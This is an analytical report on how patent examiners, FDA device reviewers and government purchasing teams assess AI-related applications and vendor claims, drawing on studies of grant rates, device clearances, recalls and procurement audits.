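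Obviousness made up about 45% of the types of rejection that examiners issued, and that share fell by 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14. Examiners need more time for obviousness rejections than for most others because they often have to combine several documents. Rejections over eligibility, novelty and disclosure did not fall. The examiner's share of the prior art listed in a patent, a rough sign of how hard the examiner searched, dropped by 2 to 5 points.

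To check whether the extra patents from a higher grant rate were sound, Frakes and Wasserman studied 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the offices spend more on each application. On average, 44% of the patents succeeded at both foreign offices, but the rate was 7 percentage points lower for those granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners. Most of the GS-14 patents would presumably have been granted at either grade, so the additional ones must have done considerably worse than average. This is the best evidence that haste produces false acceptances, although it covers only inventions that their owners thought worth protecting in all three places.

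Looser supervision after promotion seems unlikely to explain most of the 18.6-point change in grant rates. Examiners first gain formal authority to sign some of their own decisions partway through GS-13, and 14.8 points of the change had already appeared by then. Supervisors may have relaxed informally before that, but to produce the observed grant rates, they would have had to relax suddenly at each promotion and then tighten up again, and it's hard to see why they would.

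The researchers estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7 examiner, the office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. They assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. The foreign comparison supports that assumption for the extra grants, but nobody has shown that every additional refusal would be right.

### Specialists are slightly stricter

More time is of limited use to an examiner who doesn't understand the field. Righi and Simcoe (2018) studied how supervisors match applications to examiners, using 2.7 million applications, in *Patent Examiner Specialization*. They measured specialisation by the share of an examiner's other applications that fell in the same narrow technology class. Examiners one standard deviation more specialised than average had a grant rate about 3 percentage points lower and made applicants narrow their claims slightly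 more.

Righi and Simcoe suggest that specialists find relevant prior art more easily because they know the field. If so, an examiner should also be stricter in a familiar class than in an unfamiliar one, but the researchers found almost no such difference. Examiners who specialise may be stricter for some other reason, or specialised classes may attract weaker applications.

Their study also weakens the case for treating each examiner's workload as a random sample. If supervisors had assigned applications at random, about 1% of the statistical tests would have produced a very unlikely result, but about 25% did. An examiner's knowledge of a technology influences which applications they get, so a difference between two examiners may partly reflect differences in what they examine. This problem affects Lemley and Sampat's study more than Frakes and Wasserman's, which followed the same examiners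 over time. Frakes and Wasserman also found that promotion barely changed the share of an examiner's applications that came from large companies or were first filed in Europe or Japan. But examiners become more specialised with seniority, so their workload does change somewhat.

The assignment of applications to examiners was closer to random in computing than in chemistry, biotechnology or mechanical engineering. Computing examiners handled more varied applications, and the classification system described their field less well. Comparisons between examiners are therefore more reliable in the fields closest to AI, where examiners also had less chance to specialise.

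### How much of this applies to AI

These studies cover the whole patent office, so what they show about AI is mostly inferred from other fields. The 45.1 and 23.4 hours are the time allowed for AI applications and don't measure how well examiners judged them. Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates rose with promotion in all 37 of their technology groups, so time pressure probably affected AI applications too. But their data end in 2012. The office has since revised its time allowances to follow a newer classification system and put more weight on searching when it appraises examiners, according to Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing*.

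Lemley and Sampat's results for computing may be a better guide to a boom in AI applications. More than 60% of computer examiners in their sample had under a year's experience, compared with less than 20% in mechanics and chemistry, and computing had the lowest grant rate of any industry. The results suggest that a surge in applications for a new technology may partly limit the resulting growth in patents, because the office has to hire new examiners, who refuse more applications. That fits poorly with the theory that unfamiliarity leads examiners to grant AI patents too easily. But new examiners also have more time and closer supervision, so their strictness doesn't show that unfamiliarity makes examiners stricter.

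The Reddit study by Bateyko and colleagues deals with AI directly, but it examines conversations and does not measure errors. They collected 4,034 discussion threads from 2011 to 2025 and used a language model to find those about AI. After checking the threads the model flagged, they kept 134, about 3% of the total. They did not measure how many relevant threads the model missed. Some of the 134 concern the office's own AI search tools or fears for job security, so fewer than 134 are about AI inventions.

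Users also reported disagreements with and among supervisors over how patentability rules apply to AI. They debated which official guidance they could ignore. Some complained that applicants give established techniques invented names, which slows examination, especially for junior staff. In one example, an examiner began rejecting more AI applications for inadequate disclosure, and the senior examiner who reviewed the work began doing the same.

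The complaint about invented names also matters for Matcham and Schankerman's method, because a familiar technique under a new name could look further from earlier claims than it is. The measure would then miss some bad patents. If the practice is more common in AI than in other fields, the office's overall error rate would understate the rate for AI.

The forum's users chose to post, perhaps out of frustration, and used pseudonyms. The researchers combined and rewrote the quotations to protect these users. Most importantly, an examiner who complains online about neural network applications may still decide them correctly.

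### Ignorance, time, incentives or unclear law?

Four explanations for examiners' errors lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Ignorance of the field | Errors fall as examiners gain knowledge, and specialists do better than generalists |
| Lack of time | The same examiner accepts more when hours fall, and makes fewer of the slowest rejections |
| Incentives to grant | Acceptance follows rewards, and falls when careful work affects promotion |
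| Unclear law | Examiners and supervisors disagree in both directions, even with enough time and knowledge |

Lack of time is the best-supported explanation, because Frakes and Wasserman observed both of the changes it predicts. *Machine Learning at the Patent Office* (Rai, 2019) cites a 2015 GAO survey in which 67% of examiners said they had less time than they needed to search for prior art.

But the effect of time is hard to separate from that of incentives. Examiners earn credits for their first response to an application and for disposing of it, and those credits affect bonuses and promotion. When examiners get fewer hours per application, the office expects more credits from them. The quickest way to meet the target is to grant, because a grant needs almost no written justification and a rejection needs much more. Matcham and Schankerman object that Frakes and Wasserman cannot tell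 whether the promotion effect comes from these rewards, from examiners' own motivation or from the value of their time.

Examiners also seem to allow applications less often when a review of their work affects their careers. Before the office lets examiners sign their own decisions, it reviews a larger sample of their work. The advocacy blog Patent Progress reports that examiners under this review allowed applications in about 27.5% of their actions, down from 32.5%, and that the rate recovered afterwards. Some of the rise that Frakes and Wasserman found at the last two promotions could therefore be examiners relaxing after a trial period, but that can't explain the earlier rises.

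The office has its own financial reason to grant patents. Wasserman told the US Senate that examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination, and that the office relies on issue and renewal fees, which it collects only on patents it grants. But individual examiners don't receive those fees. Matcham and Schankerman's simulations also suggest that credits and pay have little effect as long as examiners care about getting decisions right. When the researchers removed that motivation from their model, invalid grants became four times as frequent. Junior examiners were more motivated on average, which may help explain why they grant less. These results depend on a model of how examiners think, so they are less direct evidence than observing what happens after examiners are promoted.

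Ignorance probably causes some of examiners' errors. Examiners' grant rates drift down between promotions, which looks like learning, and specialists are a little stricter. But the effect of specialisation is small compared with that of promotion, and none of these studies tested what examiners knew about their fields. A metallurgist assessing a neural network may also face a much larger gap in knowledge than a chemist moving between two classes of chemicals. The evidence therefore neither demonstrates nor rules out a large benefit from machine learning expertise.

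Unclear law is the explanation with the least quantitative evidence, though the disputes among supervisors are what we would expect if the law were unclear. It may matter more for AI than for most fields because eligibility and disclosure cause so much trouble there. Rejections on those grounds did not fall when examiners had less time, so giving them more time may improve their searches without settling how the rules apply to a trained model.

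### Is cheap examination rational?

Even if giving examiners more time would prevent bad patents, it might cost more than it saves. Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office is "rationally ignorant" because few patents end up in court, and examining every application thoroughly is wasteful when judges can look closely at the few that matter. Some economists proposed relying on renewal fees to remove worthless patents, on the theory that owners will let them lapse rather than pay.

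In their 2019 reply, *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman calculated that doubling examiners' hours would cost up to $660 million a year, but would more than pay for itself by reducing litigation and rounds of argument with applicants. It would also lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). Rai points out a weakness in the case for renewal fees: the owner of a socially worthless patent may keep paying them because the threat of a lawsuit is valuable to the owner.

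The reply is persuasive about the direction of the error but less so about the exact savings, which depend on how many lawsuits better examination would prevent and whether the office could find enough additional examiners. With a fixed budget, more hours for each application would mean a longer queue. Frakes and Wasserman cite an estimate that one more year of waiting could cost the world economy close to $12 billion.

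Besides giving examiners more time, an office can limit how often applicants reopen a refused application. US applicants can do so repeatedly by paying a fee. Matcham and Schankerman estimate that allowing only one round would cut the net social cost of screening, $25.5 billion for each year's applications, by 45%. Applicants would have less reason to ask for more than they deserve because they could no longer wear the examiner down. Frakes and Wasserman also recommend limiting repeat applications, along with increasing examination time and changing the fee schedule.

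Rai suggests saving time with machine learning tools that find documents with similar ideas even when the wording differs. These tools could help an examiner who doesn't know a field's vocabulary. But forum users described the office's existing similarity search as unreliable, and some said they rarely used it.

Lemley's argument also depends on someone examining the important cases properly later. Competitors have a reason to challenge a valuable patent, and a court can cancel it, although competitors may pay for years before that happens. But a faulty stroke program can injure patients before anyone can challenge the decision to allow its sale.

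## How does a medical device regulator judge an AI device, and how do cleared devices perform?

FDA reviewers see a program that flags possible strokes before its manufacturer can sell it, so they have a chance to stop a faulty one from harming patients. They demand more evidence for riskier devices. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, describes three classes of device. Class I devices need only follow general rules, such as those on manufacturing and labelling. For class II devices, the FDA adds "special controls", or requirements for one type of product. Class III includes devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm, and these need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Stroke-flagging programs belong to class II, and their manufacturers normally seek 510(k) clearance.

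In March 2026 the FDA cleared Annalise Enterprise, a neural network from the Australian company Harrison.ai. It examines head CT scans for acute infarct, which is brain tissue that has recently died for lack of blood. While the FDA was reviewing the program, the company was also asking it to exempt many similar programs from this kind of review.

### Intended use and the predicate

An applicant must state its device's intended use, which largely determines what the applicant has to prove. Harrison.ai's program helps hospitals decide which scans to read first. When it detects a possible infarct, it notifies staff and moves the scan up the radiologist's list. It never moves a scan down, so if it misses a stroke, the patient waits in the ordinary queue, as they would have without the program. The company warned that doctors must not take the absence of an alert to mean there is no stroke. A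 program meant to rule strokes out would need much stronger evidence, because a miss could end the search for the cause.

The applicant also names a predicate device, an earlier product to compare with its own. Harrison.ai chose Rapid NCCT Stroke from iSchemaView, the company that makes Rapid VO. The FDA can find two devices substantially equivalent only if it concludes that they have the same intended use and that any differences in technology raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The applicant's data must then show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Both programs read CT scans taken without contrast dye, but Rapid NCCT Stroke looks for a blocked large artery and Annalise looks mainly for dead tissue. Harrison.ai treated this as a difference in technology, and the FDA accepted the comparison.

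A weak predicate is easy to match. Rapid's reported sensitivity was 63.5%, so a new program could beat it while missing one case in three. Harrison.ai reported a sensitivity of 89.2% for its program, Annalise, at its most sensitive setting, and concluded that Annalise carried a lower risk than Rapid. But at that setting Annalise's specificity was 84.1%, compared with 95.1% for Rapid, so it would raise about three times as many false alarms among patients without the condition. The two companies also tested for different conditions in different patients, so the figures don't reliably show which program is better.

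For triage devices, an informal standard of 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity may matter more than the predicate. Harrison.ai calls it "typical, but not prescriptive" in its public summary. The manufacturer of Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a program for bleeding in the brain that the FDA cleared in November 2025, set itself a stricter version, requiring the lower end of the margin of error to exceed 80% on both measures. A reviewer with no machine learning background can easily check a result against such a standard, but meeting it does not show that a program helps patients.

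### The manufacturer's study

Harrison.ai trained its network on more than 200,000 scans and tested it on newly collected scans from five US hospital network sites. The test included 977 cases with thin image slices and 1,050 with thicker ones. At least two specialists judged each case, and a third settled disagreements.

Harrison.ai's specialists also had more advanced imaging for the stroke cases, because early infarcts are hard to see on this type of CT scan. If they had used only the scans that the program read, they would have counted patients as healthy when neither they nor the program could detect the stroke, which would have inflated the program's score.

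The network gives each scan a score, and the program sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more strokes but raises more false alarms. Harrison.ai reported results at ten combinations of threshold and slice thickness, including these four:

| Threshold | Slice thickness | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | Up to 1.5 mm | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| 0.101 | Up to 1.5 mm | 84.5% | 93.1% |
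| 0.101 | Over 1.5 mm, up to 5 mm | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| 0.120 | Over 1.5 mm, up to 5 mm | 78.1% | 91.9% |

At the same 0.101 threshold, the program raised nearly twice as many false alarms on thicker slices as on thinner ones. A reviewer can see this from the table without knowing why the network behaves that way. Sensitivity in the last row is below the 80% bar, so clearance evidently doesn't strictly require meeting it.

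A triage program also has to be fast. In an internal bench test on 277 positive cases, Harrison.ai measured an average of 81.6 seconds to produce a notification, compared with 2.5 minutes for the predicate. The company estimated that this could save an hour or more, partly because doctors at other hospitals took about 59 minutes to open a scan in an earlier study of another product. But a bench test can't measure how soon a busy doctor would respond to the alert.

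### What 45 strokes out of 50 can show

Suppose a manufacturer tests its program on 50 patients with strokes and the program finds 45. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 50 patients would probably have given a different figure. The 95% confidence interval, the usual measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 79% to 96%, so the program might miss anywhere from one stroke in 25 to one in five. If it had found 450 out of 500, the interval would be about 87% to 92%.

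The reviewer needs to know how many patients in the test had strokes, as well as the total number of patients. A test on 5,000 scans with 50 strokes measures sensitivity no more precisely than a test on 100 scans with 50 strokes.

Now suppose that the specificity is also 90%. As with Rapid VO, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the condition is:

| Out of 1,000 patients | A quarter have strokes | 2% have strokes |
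|---|---|---|
| Strokes | 250 | 20 |
| Strokes found | 225 | 18 |
| Strokes missed | 25 | 2 |
| False alarms | 75 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 75% | About 16% |

The first column might describe patients whom an ambulance crew already suspects of having a stroke, and the second might describe a hospital that runs the program on every head scan. The program is equally accurate in both, but in the second, five in six alarms are false, so staff may start to ignore them.

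Manufacturers often test on patient samples with a higher share of positive cases than any hospital would see, so that they have enough of them. In the Scaida study, 63.9% of the 294 cases had bleeding in the brain.

The arithmetic behind the table can also expose a mistake. The consultancy Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA files, describes another program for detecting brain bleeding, with a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 93.1%. According to its summary, more than 98% of unflagged scans would be free of bleeding whether 1%, 15% or 54.9% of patients had it. Anyone with a calculator can work out that the correct figure at 54.9% is about 89%. The error may be in the summary rather than in the FDA's file.

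### The reviewer's questions

Innolitics has also been an applicant, submitting CT Cardiomegaly, a program that measures the size of the heart relative to the chest. The FDA put the application on hold in a letter listing 12 major deficiencies and two minor ones, which the company had 180 days to answer. Such letters are normally confidential, so this one gives a rare view of how a reviewer assesses an application.

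Many of the questions required careful reading and some statistics, but no knowledge of how a neural network works:

- Innolitics reported the average difference between the program's measurements and the experts'. The FDA pointed out that errors in opposite directions could cancel out. If the program overestimated one heart by 10% and underestimated another by 10%, the average error would be zero. It recommended a measure that ignores direction.
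- The company described the age, sex, race and scanners in its test data but gave no separate results for these groups. The FDA asked for them.
- The test data came from 275 patients at 66 sites, or about four per site. The FDA asked where the sites were, how many cases each had supplied and whether any patient appeared more than once.
- Three radiologists had outlined the heart and chest on each scan. The FDA asked whether they had also measured the ratio between the two independently, since that ratio was the program's main output.
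- By default, the program flagged any ratio above 0.5629. The FDA asked for the source of such a precise number, because published thresholds vary.
- In the company's diagram, one component came before another whose output it needed. The FDA asked how this could work.

Other questions needed more technical knowledge. Innolitics had used the Dice score to measure how closely the program's outline of the heart overlapped with the experts'. The developers had also trained the network to maximise that score. The FDA therefore asked for a second measure, such as the greatest distance between the two outlines. Two outlines can overlap almost completely even if one has a narrow spike in the wrong place. To raise this objection, a reviewer has to know what the network was trained to do and why that makes the usual measure less convincing.

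A non-specialist may also find it harder to judge the answers than to ask the questions. For example, they may accept a company's claim that its test data were independent because the training and test sets contained different patients. A specialist would also ask whether both sets came from the same hospitals, because the network could have learned the quirks of their scanners. In the Scaida study, one of the three test hospitals had also supplied development data. A reviewer could ask for separate results from the other two.

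The FDA asked Innolitics for graphs, breakdowns and explanations, all of which the company would produce from its own data. Reviewers can consult the FDA's laboratory scientists, but they do not normally run the program on patients they choose themselves. Even if they ask good questions, they are therefore unlikely to discover a failed test that the applicant left out.

If the answers satisfy the FDA, it sends a clearance letter and publishes a summary that the manufacturer wrote. Innolitics' draft summary gave no details about how the company had validated its network, although the full application did. The FDA asked the company to add the number of patients, their demographics, the scanning equipment, the experts' method and how it had separated the test data from the training data. The FDA also told the company to explain the models and their training in the user manual.

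### New types of device and later changes

The 510(k) route requires a predicate, a comparable device already on the market. Viz's stroke program had none when the company applied to sell it, so the FDA used its De Novo route for new devices of low or moderate risk. Viz had to show that the program was safe and effective without relying on a comparison. According to Innolitics, the program had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%, and Viz compared notification times in 85 cases. The FDA's decision in 2018 created a new category of device, which allowed later triage programs to use the 510(k) route. The first reviewers of a new type of AI device have unusual influence because the requirements they set apply to later devices of that type.

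Premarket approval, the route for class III devices, also requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials. Few AI devices go through it. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports on 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 877 used the 510(k) route and 22 used De Novo, so at most four went through premarket approval.

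These routes were designed for products that stay much the same after sale, but a manufacturer may want to retrain an AI program every few months. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new 510(k). Innolitics' *Year in Review* reports a median review time of 149 days for 92 AI cardiology devices that the FDA cleared in 2025.

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. iSchemaView's plan for retraining Rapid VO is one example. Only 8 of the 92 cardiology devices had such a plan.

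These plans make the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because the reviewer has to approve a test before anyone has seen the results. A reviewer who doesn't understand the retraining can still ask whether the company will use fresh test data each time. This is important because if the company retrains the program ten times and tests every version on the same 300 scans, one version may pass because it happens to suit those scans. The reviewer can also ask whether a new version must pass for each group of patients, since a better average can hide a worse result for some groups.

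### What the public files contain

Siontis, a cardiologist at the University of Bern, and colleagues searched the public files of the 903 devices for evidence from patients. Hayes reports that they found clinical performance studies for 505, or 55.9%. For almost a quarter of the devices, the manufacturer stated that it had not done such a study. For almost a fifth, the files didn't show whether one had been done. Of the 505 studies, 145 gave information by sex and 117 by age.

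Another team read the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 and found similar gaps. Only 166 gave the device's sensitivity, 6 reported a randomised trial and 3 reported what happened to patients. About 95% gave no demographic information about study participants. Some omissions are harmless. A program that sharpens images doesn't make a diagnosis, so it has no sensitivity to report.

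A company may have done a study even if its device's summary doesn't report it. Innolitics' draft summary contained almost nothing about its test on 275 patients, but the FDA's reviewers had the results. The agency asked for more detail to meet what it called "a demand for increased transparency", so older summaries may be shorter because reviewers expected less detail.

Researchers can also classify the same summary differently. The manufacturer of Scaida wrote that "clinical tests were not conducted", but it listed under non-clinical tests a study that compared the program's results on scans from 294 patients with the judgement of three neuroradiologists. A researcher might therefore record either no clinical study or a retrospective one.

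The gaps therefore show how little the public can check, and are weaker evidence about what the FDA knew.

### What recalls show

If reviewers often accept devices on weak evidence, those devices should have more problems after sale. Researchers have searched recall records for this pattern. A recall does not always remove a product from use, and for software it often means a correction.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as a separate event, for a total of 182. Of these, 109 were due to errors in diagnosis or measurement.

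Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The researchers estimate that only 3.4% of all the AI devices had a recall in their first year and 8.2% within five years. Recalls may also be concentrated in the first year partly because most AI devices are new, and a device cleared 18 months earlier has had no time for a late recall.

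Lee and colleagues then compared devices with and without reported clinical validation, adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before or after the start of 2020. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Odds are the number of recalled devices divided by the number never recalled. If 3% of devices with reported validation had a recall, an odds ratio of 2.8 would imply about 8% for devices without it.

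A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker and less certain link. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. Among devices not yet recalled at any given time, those with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at an estimated 1.39 times the rate of those with published studies (the hazard ratio). The interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true effect could be a slightly lower risk, no difference or more than three times the risk. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information was associated with more recalls, but their estimate is too uncertain to establish this.

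Several differences in method could explain the gap between the two results:

- Lee and colleagues looked at whether a device had ever had a recall. Older devices have had more time for one, and the adjustment for clearance date was crude, since it treated a device from 2020 like one from 2024. If older devices also have thinner summaries, this would make the link look stronger. Ren and colleagues measured the time from authorisation to recall, which deals with the problem more directly.
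- The two teams compared different groups. Lee and colleagues compared devices without reported validation with those that had a retrospective or prospective study. Ren and colleagues' main comparison was between missing information and published studies.
- Ren and colleagues had only 43 recalled devices to learn from. They also used a statistical method that pulls weakly supported effects towards zero, to avoid mistaking chance for a pattern.

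The intervals overlap considerably, so the studies don't contradict each other. Both are consistent with roughly double the risk, though an odds ratio and a hazard ratio aren't quite the same measure.

Neither result shows that better validation would have prevented the recalls. According to Hayes, 664 of the 903 devices were purely software, while the others were physical products with AI in them. A scanner can be recalled for reasons unrelated to its AI. In one case, lubricating grease could leave marks on images of the head. If large scanners are less likely to have a clinical study and more likely to have mechanical faults, devices without a study would be recalled more often even if the AI worked perfectly. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device was purely software.

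Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large scanner manufacturers might also help explain the difference, since public companies may sell more complicated equipment to more hospitals, which would give users more chances to find a fault.

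Many errors also never lead to a recall, because somebody first has to notice that a product is performing worse than it should. Suppose a hospital uses a program with an advertised sensitivity of 90% on 50 stroke patients a year. The program should miss about five of them, or about ten if its real sensitivity is 80%. The staff will see the difference only if someone checks every result against the final diagnosis and records the misses. Even then, ten misses in one year could be bad luck. Some companies also fix problems through ordinary software updates, which Lee and colleagues could not count.

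The 6.3% recall rate does not measure how often the FDA wrongly accepts AI devices, because some recalls involve faults that no reviewer could have foreseen and some inaccurate programs will never be recalled.

### The dispute over exempting radiology software

Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The petition covered programs that detect or help diagnose disease on images, and triage programs like Annalise. A manufacturer would have qualified if the FDA had already cleared one of its products in the same group, but it would have had to monitor its programs after sale, train users and give them more information. Manufacturers could still have chosen the ordinary 510(k) route, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Under these terms, the clearance of Annalise in March would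 have let Harrison.ai sell a completely different triage program without another review.

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that the United States could be short 42,000 radiologists by 2033, yet uses AI in only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks. The company blames regulation for the country's lag behind Europe and Asia-Pacific. If it is right, each review delays tools that could help overworked doctors. But AI use could also be low for other reasons, such as hospitals' doubts about whether the products are worth buying.

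By law, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the FDA had not responded within 180 days. The FDA refused it on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before that deadline, according to dates in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency concluded that an exemption would be against the public interest and that it had no legal power to grant one (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

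The main disagreement was over whether one successful application shows that a company can be trusted with the next. The FDA's best evidence was its own review of every 510(k) device it had cleared under one product code over several years, which Carey describes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency had put every application on hold, always partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. In many cases the manufacturer already had an authorisation for similar software, so experience evidently did not ensure that a company's initial submission for a new device contained adequate evidence.

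This does not show that the devices would have been dangerous without review. All of them eventually passed, and a hold may improve the explanation without changing the product. The FDA could test its argument more directly by comparing first applications from experienced and inexperienced companies, and by counting how often its questions led to a different threshold, a narrower intended use or a new study.

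The two sides also disagreed about whether users would notice a bad program. The FDA can exempt a device more easily if users would spot harmful changes before they caused injury. The petition argued that radiologists could do this because they see the images themselves. The FDA replied that the correct diagnosis is often unavailable at the time. If a program flags a mammogram, the doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the program is right. This objection is strong and also applies to triage, since doctors may not know for hours or days which unflagged patients had a stroke.

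The FDA also objected that manufacturers would judge their own products' risks and choose their own monitoring, with no way for the agency to assess each plan. It suggested that companies use change control plans instead. These plans can spare a manufacturer repeated reviews of an existing program, but they wouldn't let it launch an unrelated one, which is what the petition sought.

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. RSNA, a society of radiologists, noted that it would have let entirely new products into hospitals, as well as improved versions of old ones. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) was more conditional and proposed safeguards in case the FDA agreed. The College wanted manufacturers to join an independent national registry that compares how AI programs perform in different hospitals. The FDA's guidance on monitoring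 AI after sale was still a draft, and its device center had recently lost AI staff, according to MedTech Dive (2026).

The college also warned that exempt products would have no 510(k) summary, the public's main source of information about a device's performance and limitations. Large hospitals might be able to test the software themselves, but insurers don't pay them separately for that work. Small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

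## How does a purchasing agency judge an AI vendor's claims?

A company can sell a chatbot or a weapons scanner to an American school or government department without a regulator confirming that it works. The purchasing team may therefore be the only officials who examine the vendor's claims before the agency pays. Its members usually know far more about contracts and budgets than about machine learning. But unlike patent examiners and device reviewers, they can write a performance standard into the contract and stop paying if the product falls short.

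### Five chances to test a claim

Suppose an agency wants software that finds the pages in a person's medical file that bear on a request for disability benefits. A formal purchase has five stages at which officials can test what vendors say:

1. The agency defines its need, for example software that finds 95% of the relevant pages, including handwritten ones.
2. It writes evaluation factors, the criteria for comparing vendors, and publishes them with a request for proposals.
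3. A committee scores the proposals and may ask the leading vendors for demonstrations.
4. The agency and the winner agree terms, such as what the vendor must deliver and when the agency may cancel.
5. Staff monitor whether the software performs as the vendor promised.

The first stage takes more technical knowledge than it seems to. An official who has never worked with such software may ask only for "faster decisions", without realising that the software is most likely to fail on handwriting and poor scans.

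Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, describe how one city scored a past technology purchase. Ten employees separately gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the qualifications of the project team and the project plan. They then met to pick three vendors for live demonstrations. If the benefits agency scored two invented vendors this way, the result might be:

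| Criterion (up to 15 points) | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Project team | 14 | 12 |
| Project plan | 13 | 11 |
| Price | 12 | 11 |
| References | 13 | 12 |
| Total | 52 | 46 |

Vendor A wins even if its software misses 20% of the relevant pages and Vendor B's misses 5%. If the agency had added a fifth criterion for accuracy on its own files, and given A 5 points and B 14 on it, B would have won 60 to 57.

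A specialist who joins the committee at the scoring stage can do little about gaps in the criteria. The committee has to judge all vendors on the published criteria, and the proposals mostly contain what the agency asked for. Johnson and colleagues heard of several purchases in which vendors gave basic information about their AI only when officials requested it. In one chatbot purchase, the team never discussed the risk that the chatbot would give people false information. To fix such a gap, an agency would have to rewrite its criteria and invite new proposals.

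Scores for the team and its references have some value. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated federal systems told GAO that the quality of a vendor's service affects results more than that of its algorithms. But a good team with satisfied customers elsewhere may still offer software that fails on this agency's files, and no score in the table would show that.

### What federal buyers lack

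The broadest evidence on federal purchases comes from GAO's April 2026 audit. The auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. They read 44 contracts and agreements, awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed officials at those four agencies and the Department of Commerce. They chose the acquisitions for variety, so the sample can't show how common any problem is across the government.

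Officials at all five agencies said they had limited access to subject matter experts, such as data scientists and software engineers. Their agreement is a little less striking than it sounds, because GAO grouped problems that most of the agencies had raised into six areas and then confirmed each area with all five. Several cases in the audit suggest how the shortage causes harm, but the audit doesn't measure how many bad purchases result, because it didn't compare purchases made with expert help to those made without it.

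The clearest case involves the Department of Veterans Affairs, which was buying software to help assess veterans' requests for benefits. Its officials struggled to write effective evaluation factors because they had too little technical expertise. They told auditors they needed the right experts at the award stage to select the vendors most able to speed up benefits.

Vague requirements can also make a contract hard to enforce. One example is the Department of Defense's Maven, which analyses images to identify potential military targets for people to assess. The department wanted the technology quickly, so it first funded Maven without clear written requirements. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to account for the weekly deliverables they needed. They have since added performance requirements, and reported trying out several vendors under small contracts before making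 larger commitments.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that estimated damage to buildings from aerial images taken after disasters. By using it, officials found that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They gave the vendor feedback to improve the model but did not record that feedback. FEMA then chose to use the same vendor for another 12 months, so staff elsewhere in the country could have relied on the model without knowing its weaknesses. FEMA had also failed to obtain the right to share the model's results with state governments. It had retired the model by February 2026.

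Veterans Affairs made a better decision about SoKat, a program that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking so that staff could alert crisis responders. The department retired it in January 2023, before putting it into production, because it did not improve on existing tools by enough to justify the extra cost. This was arguably a success, since officials compared the product with what they already had and acted on the result. But here too, officials didn't write down what they had learned, although the department was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO studied required staff to record such lessons, but all four agreed to start requiring it.

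An agency can reject some vendor proposals without technical knowledge. One company wanted about $300,000 a year for each Army combat vehicle that used its targeting software, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and the Army turned it down. Other costs are easier to miss. Officials on another Army project said buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing infrastructure it will need for years afterwards.

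Agencies under time pressure may also give up contract terms that would let them check a product later. FEMA could not meet its deadlines with a new contract for software that drafts disaster plans, so it used an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add. As a result, officials could not require the vendor to do further testing after the award. But an ordinary contract can take two years to award, according to Veterans Affairs leaders, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

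### AI that arrives without a review

All of this depends on somebody recognising the purchase as an AI purchase and sending it through the formal stages, which often doesn't happen in city governments. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They recruited them through personal contacts and those contacts' colleagues. The sample leans towards large cities, which probably have more specialists than most, yet five of the seven cities had no capacity to build AI themselves.

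The officials described several ways for AI to arrive without a competition or a negotiated contract:

- Employees can make small purchases with a government payment card. In some cities, nobody else has to know.
- Some tools cost nothing, either because the company offers a free version or because a company, university or foundation donates them.
- A city can adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated, usually without reopening its terms.
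- A vendor can add AI features to software that the city already uses.

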